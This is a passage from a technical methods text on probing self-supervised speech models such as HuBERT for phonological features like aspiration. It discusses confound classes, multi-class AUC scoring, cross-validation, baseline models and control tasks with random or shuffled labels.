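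The clusters seem to be distinct in real models. In *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025) conclude that features from self-supervised speech models capture the different pronunciations of a phoneme better than standard spectral features do. There is also evidence that models represent cues in the additive form the counterexample requires. In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier version of their vector-arithmetic test on 19 phonological features. On TIMIT, the analogies held in 94% of cases for the last layer of a large HuBERT model, compared with 19% and 0% for two kinds of spectral features. The features they tested include labial place and, in a collection covering 95 other languages, the feature that marks aspiration.

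The analysis shows that the probes in the aspiration experiment could have reached the same scores by using the combined cue, not that they did. One can also defend the experiment on the grounds that "aspirated, or after [s]" is close to the actual rule for /p/ in English, and that human listeners also take the [s] into account. But it matters whether HuBERT or the probe combines the cues. If HuBERT merges them into a single feature, it represents something like the phoneme, but if it only records each cue separately, the probe does the merging, using labels supplied by the researcher.

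### Choosing a confound class

A researcher can run the check in the table above before training a probe on the speech representations. This involves listing the types of input, recording the value of every surface cue for each type, and looking for a weighted sum of the cues that sorts the types correctly. With more than a handful of cues, the researcher can instead fit the three-class probe to the cue values alone. If either method sorts the types correctly, the confound class does not rule out the explanation it was meant to rule out, and the list shows which cues still separate the types.

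The most useful confound item has the surface cue but the opposite value of the target property. The k of "skill" has the cue but is not part of the contrast between /p/ and /b/, so the phonemic task needs a /b/ after [s]. No English word starts with that sequence, but Monpeán González lists prefixed words in which b, d or g follows an s, including "disband", "misdeal" and "disgust". The b of "disband" and the p of "speak" are both unaspirated labial stops after [s], but they have different labels, so no combination of those three cues can classify both correctly.

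Such items have to go into the /b/ class. In a separate class, they would still let the probe separate /p/ from /b/ by the shortcut, provided it could identify the new items in some other way. Words like "disband" would also introduce new cues, because the stop is in the middle of the word and follows a boundary between prefix and stem. The /p/ class would therefore need words such as "despair" to match the position. Even then, the boundary would remain as a difference, and few words would be suitable. Words like "miscalculate" could play a similar role in the phonetic task, because speakers usually aspirate a stop after [s] when a clear prefix boundary comes between them.

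Where only a separate class is possible, its members should resemble the target items as closely as they can. The six consonants in the labial confound class vary considerably in how similar they are to the p of "speak". The t and k after [s] are also unaspirated stops and differ from it mainly in place of articulation. The l, m, n and w aren't oral stops, and a probe can probably tell them apart from the p easily. An average over all six hides how the probe does on the difficult ones, so the results are better reported separately. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues' later paper on word endings, *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025), uses very close lookalikes, such as "besides", which looks like an inflected form of "beside" but isn't one.

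The labels and the cue values both need checking against the recordings. *Voice onset time, frication, and aspiration in word-initial consonant clusters* (1975) reports aspiration in clusters of [s] and a sonorant (such as l, m, n or w), so some of the confound items may be aspirated. The counterexample still holds, because a confound score of $2s + 2a + 1 - 2t$ works for both aspirated and unaspirated items. Some items in the aspirated class may also have little aspiration, because the pattern for that class requires only a word-initial p before a vowel. Beguš notes that aspiration before an unstressed vowel, as in "police", can be as short as after [s]. A researcher who wants a clean phonetic contrast can restrict the items to stressed syllables or measure the voice onset time of each one.

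No confound class can work when the cue helps define the target, as a word-initial [s] helps define the English stop after it. The listeners heard "ba" turn into a /p/ when [s] came before it, which suggests that splicing an [s] onto a recording of "beak" would not supply the missing /b/ after [s] and would leave the researcher with no correct label. Before building a confound class, it therefore helps to check whether the cue and the target property can vary independently in the language. If they can't, the test can be moved to a position in the word where they do.

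## Scoring a three-class probe with ROC/AUC

Without the third cue in the counterexample above, a probe cannot distinguish the p of "speak" from the k of "skill". The confound class is meant to expose this failure, but the failure is easy to miss because Martin and colleagues give each probe a single score, averaged over pairs of classes, and a probe that fails this way can still average above 0.9.

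### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a two-class probe gives six test consonants these scores for /p/:

| Consonant | Score for /p/ | Share of /p/ items accepted | Share of /b/ items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| /p/ | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| /p/ | 0.7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| /b/ | 0.6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| /p/ | 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| /b/ | 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| /b/ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The researcher turns scores into answers by picking a threshold and accepting every item at or above it as /p/. The last two columns show the result as the threshold drops to each score in turn. Plotting the share of /p/ items accepted (vertical axis) against the share of /b/ items accepted (horizontal axis) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Here the curve's height is 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest. The area under the curve (AUC) is 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9, or 0.89.

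Counting pairs gives the same number. There are nine ways to pair a /p/ with a /b/, and the /p/ has the higher score in eight of them. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, recommend computing the AUC from ranks, since smoothing the curve first can bias the result. With $n_0$ items in one class, $n_1$ in the other, and $S_0$ as the sum of the first class's ranks from lowest score to highest,

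$$\hat{A} = \frac{S_0 - n_0(n_0+1)/2}{n_0 n_1}$$

The three /p/ items have ranks 3, 5 and 6, so the formula again gives (14 − 6)/9 = 8/9. Two items with the same score count as half a correct pair, and the calculations below depend on this convention. Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu (2009) include it in their definition in *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*.

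### Why not accuracy?

If 900 test words begin with /p/ and 100 with /b/, a probe that answers /p/ with the same score for every word is 90% accurate. Its AUC is only 0.5, because each /p/ word ties with each /b/ word. The AUC compares one class's scores with the other's, so adding more words of either class doesn't systematically change it. This is useful for phonetic probes because word lists rarely contain equal numbers of each type of consonant. But using AUC changes only the scoring, so a probe trained on 900 /p/ words and 100 /b/ words may still learn different weights from one trained on equal numbers.

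The AUC also needs no threshold, which is why it stayed above chance in the earlier recording-level example while accuracy did not. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) recommends that researchers start from the aspect of performance they care about. A probing study tests whether the representation separates two classes and has no use for the predicted labels themselves, so a measure of ranking fits.

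Hand, who co-wrote the 2001 paper with Till, has argued that the AUC is incoherent as a summary of how well a classifier performs across thresholds. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, by Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, responds to that argument. The dispute matters most to people who will act on a classifier's decisions. A more relevant weakness for probes, which Hand and Till already mention, is that a single area does not show when two ROC curves cross and each probe is better over part of the range.

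### Three classes

A three-class probe has no single ROC curve. One extension, one-vs-rest, computes an AUC for each class against the other two pooled together. The other, one-vs-one, computes an AUC for each pair of classes, leaving out items from the third.

Hand and Till chose pairs. They define $A(i|j)$ as the probability that a random member of class $i$ gets a higher score for class $i$ than a random member of class $j$ does. With two classes, $A(i|j)$ and $A(j|i)$ are equal. With three they can differ, because the probabilities for $i$ and $j$ no longer add up to one. Hand and Till therefore average the two to get $A(i,j)$, and then average over all pairs of the $c$ classes:

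$$M = \frac{2}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i<j} A(i,j)$$

They compared this measure with accuracy on eight data sets, using three classification methods on each. The two measures ranked the methods differently on four of the data sets. Ferri and colleagues compared 18 measures and found that they disagree more when there are many classes, when class sizes are very unequal, or when there is little data.

Martin and colleagues weight each pair by how common its classes are. If $p_i$ is the share of items in class $i$, the weighted average is

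$$M_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(p_i+p_j)\,A(i,j)}{\sum_{i<j}(p_i+p_j)}$$

With three classes, the denominator is always 2 because each class belongs to two pairs. The weighting makes the summary depend on class sizes even if every pairwise AUC stays the same, so the summary loses part of the AUC's main advantage.

Anyone computing this score should check which formula their software uses. *Metrics and scoring*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, prints the weighted version without the right divisor, so a perfect three-class probe would score 2/3 by that formula. The code in *_base.py*, by Gramfort, Blondel and colleagues, correctly divides by the sum of the weights, so a perfect probe scores 1. The guide cites Ferri and colleagues for the weighting, but their formula differs from both because it weights each $A(i|j)$ by the share of class $i$ alone.

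Another drawback of one-vs-rest is its sensitivity to class sizes. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score*, this sensitivity remains even without weighting, because class sizes determine the make-up of each "rest" group. The function returns separate scores only for one-vs-rest, so a researcher who wants the AUC for each pair of classes has to select the items of those two classes and compute it directly, which takes a few lines of code.

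### What a cue-only probe scores

Now take a probe that receives only two facts about each consonant, whether it comes directly after [s] and whether it is aspirated. "Speak" and "skill" have the same values for both, so the probe must give them identical scores. If the three classes are equally large and half of the /p/ items come after [s], the best-fitting probabilities are:

| Consonant in | /p/ | /b/ | Confound |
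|---|---|---|---|
| peak | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| speak | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| beak | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| skill | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The probe assigns every "speak" item to the confound class. Yet it separates /p/ from /b/ perfectly and /b/ from the confound class perfectly, so both pairs score 1. In the remaining pair, "peak" items beat the confound items and "speak" items tie with them. If $f$ is the share of /p/ items that come after [s], the AUC for this pair is

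$$(1-f)\cdot 1 + f\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\frac{f}{2}$$

With $f$ = 0.5, the AUC for /p/ against the confound class is 0.75, and the average over the three pairs is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. One-vs-rest gives the same average here, with AUCs of 0.875 for /p/, 1 for /b/ and 0.875 for the confound class. The example uses exact ties for simplicity, but a probe that put "speak" and "skill" in random order would have the same expected score.

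For classes of any size, the unweighted average is $1 - f/6$ and the weighted one is

$$M_w = 1-\frac{f\,(p_1+p_C)}{4}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_C$ are the shares of /p/ and confound items in the data.

| /p/, /b/ and confound items | $f$ | /p/ vs confound | Unweighted average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 25%, 60%, 15% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
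| 28%, 12%, 60% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.985 |

In the second row, a large /b/ class raises the weighted score even though the probe doesn't separate any pair of classes better. The last row is more worrying because, when few /p/ items come after [s], even the pair that contains the failure scores 0.95, since most of its comparisons involve "peak". If every /p/ came after [s], the probe could not tell /p/ from the confound class at all, but its unweighted average would still be 0.83.

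The two cues alone could explain the near-ceiling scores in the aspiration study. In the second row of the table, a probe that uses only these cues scores 0.95, far above the chance level of 0.5. Martin and colleagues report neither the number of items in each class nor the AUC for each pair, so readers cannot calculate the cue-only score for their data. A score close enough to 1 would rule out this cue-only probe as the explanation, but how close depends on $f$.

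Class sizes also affect the comparison between the phonemic and phonetic tasks. In the phonetic task, "speak" belongs with "beak", so the same two cues fail on a different pair of classes, and $f$ becomes the share of that combined class that comes after [s]. Suppose the data contain 300 words like "peak", 100 like "speak", 100 like "beak" and 300 confound words. The cue-only probe then has a weighted score of 0.945 on the phonemic task and 0.922 on the phonetic one. If there were more words like "beak" than like "peak", the phonetic score would be higher. Word counts, as well as voice onset time and pitch, could therefore explain some of the untrained model's unexpected phonemic advantage. Publishing the counts would let readers calculate how much they contribute.

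### Reporting the pairs separately

The simplest remedy is to report all three pairwise AUCs next to the average. In the equal-sized example, they are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.75, so the reader can see which pair is the problem. But a pair can also have a high AUC because the difficult items are rare, as in the last row of the table, so the researcher should also compute the AUC among items that share the cue. In this data set, that means comparing only the /p/ items after [s] with the confound items. The cue-only probe scores 0.5 on this comparison whatever the class sizes are.

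The full pair is a mixture of this comparison and the easy one. Writing $A_s$ for the AUC of "speak" against the confound items and $A_0$ for that of "peak" against them,

$$A(\text{/p/, confound}) = f A_s + (1-f) A_0$$

If $A_0$ is 1 and the pair's AUC is 0.95, then $A_s$ is 0.9 when half the /p/ items come after [s], but only 0.5 when a tenth of them do. The same published AUC can therefore occur whether $A_s$ reflects good separation or no separation.

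A high $A_s$ shows that the probe uses something besides [s] and aspiration, but, as in the counterexample, that could be the consonant's place and manner rather than the phoneme.

Researchers should also report the cue-only score, computed on the same items and with the same averaging as the main result. They can calculate it by hand, as above, or fit a probe to the cue values alone. Either way, the score should use every known cue. For the aspiration task, adding the third cue from the earlier counterexample raises the cue-only score to 1, which no score on the main task can exceed.

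### Scores near the ceiling

A probe that ranks every pair of items correctly has an AUC of 1, however far apart the classes are. Well before that point, the AUC rises more slowly as the classes move apart. For two classes whose scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, Hand and Till give the AUC as $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{2})$, where $\mu$ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92, 3 gives 0.98 and 4 gives 0.998.

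Two models that both score 0.99 may therefore differ considerably in how clearly they separate the classes. Reducing the representations to a few components, as Martin and colleagues did, keeps scores further below 1, where such differences are easier to see. Scoring only the hardest comparison, such as "speak" against the t and k of the confound class, does the same without altering the representation. Converting the AUC back into a distance with the formula above is less reliable because it assumes normal distributions, and a small test set can easily yield an AUC of exactly 1, which corresponds to an infinite distance.

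### Cross-validation and what to hold out

A researcher who tries ten penalty strengths and reports the best test score has partly selected for luck. Nested cross-validation, as in the aspiration study, prevents this because the test items play no part in choosing the penalty. The same rule applies to any other setting chosen by its score. Plotting all layers, as Martin and colleagues do, avoids the problem, but researchers who report only the best layer should choose it in the inner loop. Steps that don't use the labels, such as computing principal components, bias the score less when they include the test items, although it is still better to fit them on the training data alone.

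*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* cautions that the way researchers combine scores across folds matters, especially when classes are unequal in size. They can average the folds' AUCs or pool all the scores and compute one AUC. For example, if a /p/ scores 0.9 and a /b/ 0.6 in one fold, and a /p/ scores 0.5 and a /b/ 0.2 in another, each fold has an AUC of 1. The pooled scores give only 0.75, because the second fold's /p/ scores below the first fold's /b/. Each fold has its own probe, and the probes' scores may be on different scales. Averaging avoids this problem, provided that every fold contains enough items of the rarest type. With 30 "speak" words and ten folds, each fold has about three.

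None of this helps if the training and test items are too alike. When a corpus contains several recordings of each word, a random split puts some recordings of "speak" in training and others in testing, and the probe can succeed by recognising the word. Using only one recording per word doesn't fully solve the problem, because "speak", "speaker" and "speaking" share the same sounds around the stop. Keeping such word families in one fold is safer.

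Speakers need to be held out as well as words, and holding out both at once reduces the data available in each round. With five groups of speakers and five groups of words, each test set consists of one speaker group saying one word group, or 1/25 of the recordings. Training can use the 16/25 that share no speaker or word with the test set. The remaining 8/25 share one or the other, so that round can't use them.

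The same grouping matters when estimating the score's uncertainty. Hand and Till recommend the bootstrap for their multi-class measure because the pairwise AUCs depend on each other, which makes a formula for the standard error hard to derive. In a bootstrap, the researcher samples the test items with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this perhaps a thousand times and takes the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. Drawing single recordings would make the interval too narrow, since 50 recordings of one word are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about English words. Drawing words or speakers, along with all their recordings, gives a more realistic interval. To compare two models or two tasks, the researcher should compute the difference within each resample, because the same difficult words lower both scores.

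The aspiration study has a single speaker, so an interval can be computed only over words. It would indicate how much the result might change with other words in the same voice, but not with other speakers.

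## Comparison models and control tasks

A probe score of 0.95 is hard to interpret without knowing what the same probe would score if the target property were absent. Researchers can estimate this baseline by replacing the network with plain acoustic features, an untrained copy, or a copy trained on other sounds, and testing on the same items. They can also train the probe on the original network with random labels instead of the real ones.

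| Replacement | If the probe scores almost as high | If the probe scores much lower |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features | A linear probe can read the label from the spectrum | The network makes the label easier to read than the spectrum does |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the input are enough | Training contributes |
| Network trained on non-speech audio | Learning from sound in general is enough | Training on speech contributes |
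| Random labels, one per word | The probe can memorise words | Memorising words doesn't explain the real score |

Martin and colleagues used all three replacement models in the aspiration study, where the network trained on non-speech audio also reached the ceiling.

### Acoustic features

If a probe on log-mel features does as well as a probe on the network, the network's score is not evidence that it encodes anything more abstract than acoustics. If the log-mel probe does worse, abstraction is only one possible reason. A HuBERT frame contains information about neighbouring frames, while a single log-mel frame contains almost none, and this difference alone may explain the network's higher score. A HuBERT frame also has 768 dimensions instead of 80, which gives the probe more weights to fit. Joining eleven consecutive log-mel frames into one 880-dimensional vector reduces both differences.

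The form of the information is harder to equalise. Voice onset time, for example, is a duration, which a weighted sum of band energies measures only indirectly. A network can compute this duration and encode it along a separate direction. A linear probe would then perform better on the network's representations than on the spectrum because the acoustic cue is easier to decode, even if the network represents no phoneme category.

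### Untrained networks

In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) showed why speech researchers need to compare a trained network with an untrained copy. None of the earlier phoneme-probing studies they reviewed had reported this comparison.

Chrupała and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of three networks. Two were recurrent networks, which process a recording step by step and carry information forward. One was trained to transcribe speech, and the other to match spoken captions to pictures. The third was a Transformer trained to transcribe speech. They fitted one linear probe to single frames, to predict the phoneme in each frame, and another to vectors pooled over a whole utterance, to predict which phonemes it contained.

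On single frames, the untrained recurrent networks did almost as well as the trained ones, but the untrained Transformer did clearly worse than the trained one. Chrupała and colleagues attribute this to how the architectures combine information over time. Even with random weights, a recurrent network combines each moment with those just before it and recombines the features at every layer, which can make phonemes easier to decode with a linear probe. A random Transformer mixes all the moments of a recording from its first layer on, so its activations are close to noise.

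With whole utterances, the trained recurrent networks clearly outperformed the untrained ones, because averaging the untrained networks' activations over time leaves vectors near zero. A researcher who had probed only single frames would have concluded that training barely affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes. Chrupała and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting an untrained baseline and using more than one method of analysis.

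These networks predate the widespread probing of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but the explanation still matters for surface cues. The recurrent networks show that an untrained architecture can pass on traces of neighbouring sounds, so a probe can read a cue before the model has learned anything. The Transformer result suggests that, if random weights scramble the input, a trained Transformer can beat its untrained copy simply by preserving the acoustics. For models of this type, a large lead over the untrained copy is weak evidence that the model learned more than this, unless it also beats the acoustic features.

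### Networks trained on other sounds

A network trained on traffic, music and animal calls can still do well on speech tasks. In *Self-Supervised Convolutional Audio Models are Flexible Acoustic Feature Learners*, Ogg (2025) trained three copies of a small convolutional network, one on about 5,000 hours of speech, one on a similar amount of other audio and one on both. He fitted a linear layer to each network's output for several tasks, including recognising 35 spoken words and 110 speakers. The type of training audio made only a small difference to performance. The distances between recordings were similar in all three networks, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.95. These distances followed overall loudness, spectral variability and, for musical notes, pitch.

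Ogg trained his networks to give the same output for altered versions of a recording, such as one with added noise, and to produce one vector per recording. He notes that self-supervised Transformers still need to be tested the same way. WavLM, a speech-trained Transformer he included for context, did very well on the speech tasks but tended to do poorly on the others. Recognising whole words from a short list is easier than separating two pronunciations of a stop, so training on speech may matter more for fine phonetic distinctions.

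### Nine levels of structure in Dutch

De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) make the most extensive use of a non-speech baseline in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*. They trained six models on the same 831 hours of Dutch conversations, interviews, news and read speech: two wav2vec 2.0 models, two HuBERT models from the first training stage and two from the second. The models in each pair had different random starting points. All the test speech came from one male audiobook reader, so differences between speakers could not affect the scores.

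They measured nine levels of structure at every layer and at many points during training:

| Level | Measure |
|---|---|
| Acoustics; word meaning | Correlation between distances in the network and distances in acoustic features or text-based word vectors |
| Phones; syllable forms; syllable types (such as consonant-vowel-consonant); word forms; part of speech | How well the categories form separate clusters after a linear projection fitted to separate them |
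| Homophones | How often a word is closer to another recording of the same word than to a word that sounds the same |
| Syntax | Share of the grammatical links between words that a linear probe recovers |

The part-of-speech task used 50 words in each of four categories, and no word appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing each word's category.

The baseline was a wav2vec 2.0 model that Orhan and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on 900 hours of non-speech recordings from AudioSet. After further training, it classified everyday sound scenes reasonably well, and showed some ability to recognise patterns in sequences of sounds. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* reports that this ability in wav2vec 2.0 doesn't appear to improve with exposure to speech.

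After 100,000 steps, the Dutch models generally represented every level of linguistic structure better than the baseline did. In the wav2vec 2.0 model whose training de Heer Kloots and colleagues describe in detail, most linguistic scores passed the baseline's after about 10,000 steps, but part of speech took about 25,000 and syntax about 50,000. In the first-stage HuBERT model, layer 6 did not beat the baseline on part of speech or syntax even at the end of training. A researcher who probed that layer without the baseline could have attributed its scores on these two levels to training on Dutch, even though a model trained on other sounds also reaches them.

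The comparison is cleanest for wav2vec 2.0, because the baseline has the same architecture and training objective. HuBERT models differ from the baseline in both training audio and objective, so either could contribute to a higher score. The objective does matter, because the second-stage HuBERT models scored higher than the first-stage ones at every linguistic level after training on the same recordings. De Heer Kloots and colleagues also did not test whether the speech had to be Dutch. A model trained on another language would be a closer comparison for claims about Dutch phonemes or grammar, because it would also have learned whatever can be learned from speech in general.

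#### Syntax and word order

Word adjacency is an obvious surface cue for the syntax probe, because grammatically linked words are often neighbours. In "the old dog barked loudly", the links are the–dog, old–dog, dog–barked and barked–loudly. A probe that links each word to the next, without using grammatical information, gets three of the four right, a score of 75%.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared the structures the probe recovered with both the true parses and simple chains of neighbouring words. The structures were closer to the true parses in all the speech-trained models, but closer to the chains in the non-speech baseline. This suggests that the baseline's syntax score came mostly from word order, which the network could encode because sounds close together in time share context.

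The check shows that plain word order does not fully explain the Dutch models' scores. Other cues to grammatical structure could still contribute, such as pauses and intonation at phrase boundaries, or short, weakly pronounced function words that usually attach to a nearby noun.

#### Homophones

Each trial of the homophone task uses three recordings with the same phonetic transcription, only two of which are of the same written word. Many of the Dutch pairs are present and past forms of one verb, such as *aanbelanden* and *aanbelandden*. The network succeeds if its vectors for the two recordings of the same word are more alike than those for two different words. Chance accuracy is 50%.

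An above-chance score on homophones may not require information about meaning or grammar. De Heer Kloots and colleagues caution that speakers may pronounce homophones slightly differently even when the transcriptions match. A network could then score above chance from a small difference in vowel length alone. The word-meaning scores have a similar weakness because the text-based word vectors may also contain information about parts of words, and therefore about word form.

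The non-speech baseline only partly addresses this problem. It shows how well a network separates homophones after learning from other sounds, but a network trained on speech may become more sensitive to these small differences in pronunciation.

### When the cue improves with training

A trained network can outperform any comparison model without representing the target property, because training on speech can also make surface cues easier to read. Suppose a trained and an untrained network both encode only a cue that agrees with the label for 95% of items. If a probe reads the cue correctly 70% of the time from the untrained network and 90% of the time from the trained one, with random errors, it will get 68% and 86% of the labels right. The trained network leads by 18 points, although neither network represents the target.

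Real cues do improve in this way. Tanibata and colleagues tracked several acoustic and prosodic properties during the training of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. The table gives the best layer's F1 score, with an error of one frame allowed for phoneme boundaries.

| Property | After 100 steps | HuBERT, end of training | wav2vec 2.0, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch relative to the speaker's range | about 0.74 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.85–0.86 |
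| Phoneme boundaries | 0.65–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Word stress | 0.58–0.60 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Pitch can help to separate /p/ from /b/, and stress goes with aspiration in English. A model that encodes pitch and stress better after training will therefore score higher on those contrasts too, whether or not it has learned a phoneme category. In the Dutch study, the acoustic scores also rose sharply over the first 10,000 steps. Tanibata and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching non-speech model, so they can't tell how much of the early scores comes from the architecture and the input.

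The objection is strong, but researchers can test it for any cue they can measure by probing for that cue in the same layers as the target. If the target becomes easier to decode in layers where the cue becomes harder to decode, the cue is unlikely to explain the improvement. Between the end of HuBERT's first stage and the end of its second, the average phoneme score in layers 5 to 8 rose from 0.65 to 0.74, while the share of variance in absolute pitch that a probe explained in those layers fell from 0.85 to 0.78. Absolute pitch is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement. Pitch relative to the speaker's range remains a possible explanation, since it was easiest to decode in the middle layers.

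If a probe performs better on the speech-trained model than on all three comparison models, this shows that speech training made some property correlated with the label easier to decode. Identifying that property requires other evidence.

### Random labels

The remaining control keeps the network and changes the task. Hewitt and Liang developed it for text models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) because a flexible probe might learn the task from its training data instead of finding the answer in the representation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

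A control task tests how easily a probe can learn such mappings. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. "Walk" might become an adjective, and then every occurrence of "walk" was an adjective, in training and test sentences alike. Because nothing about the grammar of "walk" predicts its new tag, the probe has to recognise the word and remember the answer. The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

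$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

They tested probes on ELMo, a text model whose upper layers give each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. For comparison, they ran an untrained network on ELMo's context-free word vectors. The task had 45 tags.

| Representation | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
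| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did barely better than the linear probe on the real tags and far better on the random ones. Its real score is weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise so many words could score well by doing so. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably help. Linear probes were among the most selective, but even they learned most of the random tags.

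Selectivity also ranks the representations differently from accuracy. Layer 2 of ELMo has the highest selectivity, although its accuracy is slightly lower than layer 1's and barely higher than the untrained network's. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 and the untrained network rely more on recognising the word.

Later work has questioned what the control score measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task is unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The best strategy for a control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unseen words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although other tests in the paper indicated that the probe was selective. The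 paper questions the assumption that the control score is due to the probe alone. A probe can look up a word's random tag only if the representation identifies the word, so the score also depends on the representation.

### Why selectivity misses a real cue

Belinkov describes selectivity as a check on memorisation, and this narrow reading is the right one, but researchers often draw a broader conclusion from high selectivity. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, takes high selectivity to suggest that the probe is extracting linguistic properties, and low selectivity to suggest that it may be using spurious cues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

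Random labels remove the label's connection to the target, but also its connection to every surface cue. Most words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, so a probe that detects the ending will do well on real adverbs. In the control task, the "-ly" words have random tags, so the ending is useless. This lowers the control score and raises selectivity, which makes the probe look as if it has detected grammar. The same happens when a neighbouring word or sound predicts the real label.

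In the earlier two-number example, one number encoded the consonant imperfectly and the other encoded the recording level, which agreed with the label 95% of the time. If each word gets a random label, neither number helps the probe, and with a large vocabulary its AUC is about 0.5. A representation with only the recording level then has a selectivity of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and one with only the consonant has 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, so the confounded probe has higher selectivity than the probe that uses the consonant.

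Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do better than chance on a control task only for words that also occur in its training data. This is a further problem for phonetic studies. In the aspiration study, each word occurs once, so the probe has no way to learn the random labels of the test words, and selectivity would just be the real score minus chance. The same is true of any study that keeps the test words out of training, which already prevents the memorisation that control tasks measure.

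Assigning random labels to phonemes instead of words would not make a useful control. With only 38 phonemes, this mostly renames or merges the classes, and a probe that recognises the phonemes can learn many of the new labels. Selectivity would then be low even for an excellent representation.

### Aiming the control at a named cue

A different way of randomising the labels does detect a known cue. The researcher shuffles the real labels only among items that share the same value of the cue. In the example, this means shuffling the b and p labels among the loud recordings and, separately, among the quiet ones. The shuffled labels still go with loudness as closely as before, so the control probe can use the cue, but any other information about the consonant is lost. These are the expected AUCs:

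| What the representation encodes | Real labels | Random label per word | Shuffled within loud and quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording level only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Consonant only | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Selectivity against the shuffled labels is zero when the representation contains only the recording level, 0.06 when it contains only the consonant and 0.03 when it contains both. These values are small because the cue and the label agree so often, but selectivity is positive only when the representation contains the consonant.

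*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this method to two text models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can use position. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, with an average AUC difference of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen. Position alone doesn't explain those scores, although a cue that varies within a position still could.

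The method works only if items with the same cue value have different labels. In the aspiration study, aspiration and a preceding [s] together determine the label, so shuffling the /p/ and /b/ labels within each combination would leave every label unchanged. The control probe would then score the same as the real one, and selectivity would be zero whatever HuBERT represents.

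## Test items that hold the surface cue constant

The aspiration data contain no consonants that have the same cue values but different labels. A researcher who can choose or record the items can include such consonants, so that the cue doesn't predict the label when training begins.

### Balancing the cue across classes

Suppose the earlier recording-level example had 1,000 b's and 1,000 p's, with 950 loud b's, 50 quiet b's, 50 loud p's and 950 quiet p's. Keeping 50 of each combination discards nine-tenths of the data but makes loudness equally common in both classes. Logistic regression then gives loudness a weight of zero, and the probe scores 80%, the most it can reach using the target alone. If the representation contains only loudness, the probe scores 50%.

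The training set needs balancing as well as the test set, because a probe trained on the original data would still rely on loudness. It would score 50% on the 200 balanced items whether or not the target could be linearly decoded from the representation.

Balancing recorded speech data can remove most of it. In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied speakers of African American English, who often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes". They started with over 85,000 recorded words in 48 types of cluster. Keeping seven types, with about as many reduced as full pronunciations in each, left 6,760 words. Making the seven types equally common as well left 676.

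The dataset includes at most 200 reduced and 200 full pronunciations of any word, because a few words, such as "just" and "and", dominated the recordings. This limit stops the most common words from predicting the label. A rarer word that speakers nearly always reduce could still predict it.

### Matched pairs

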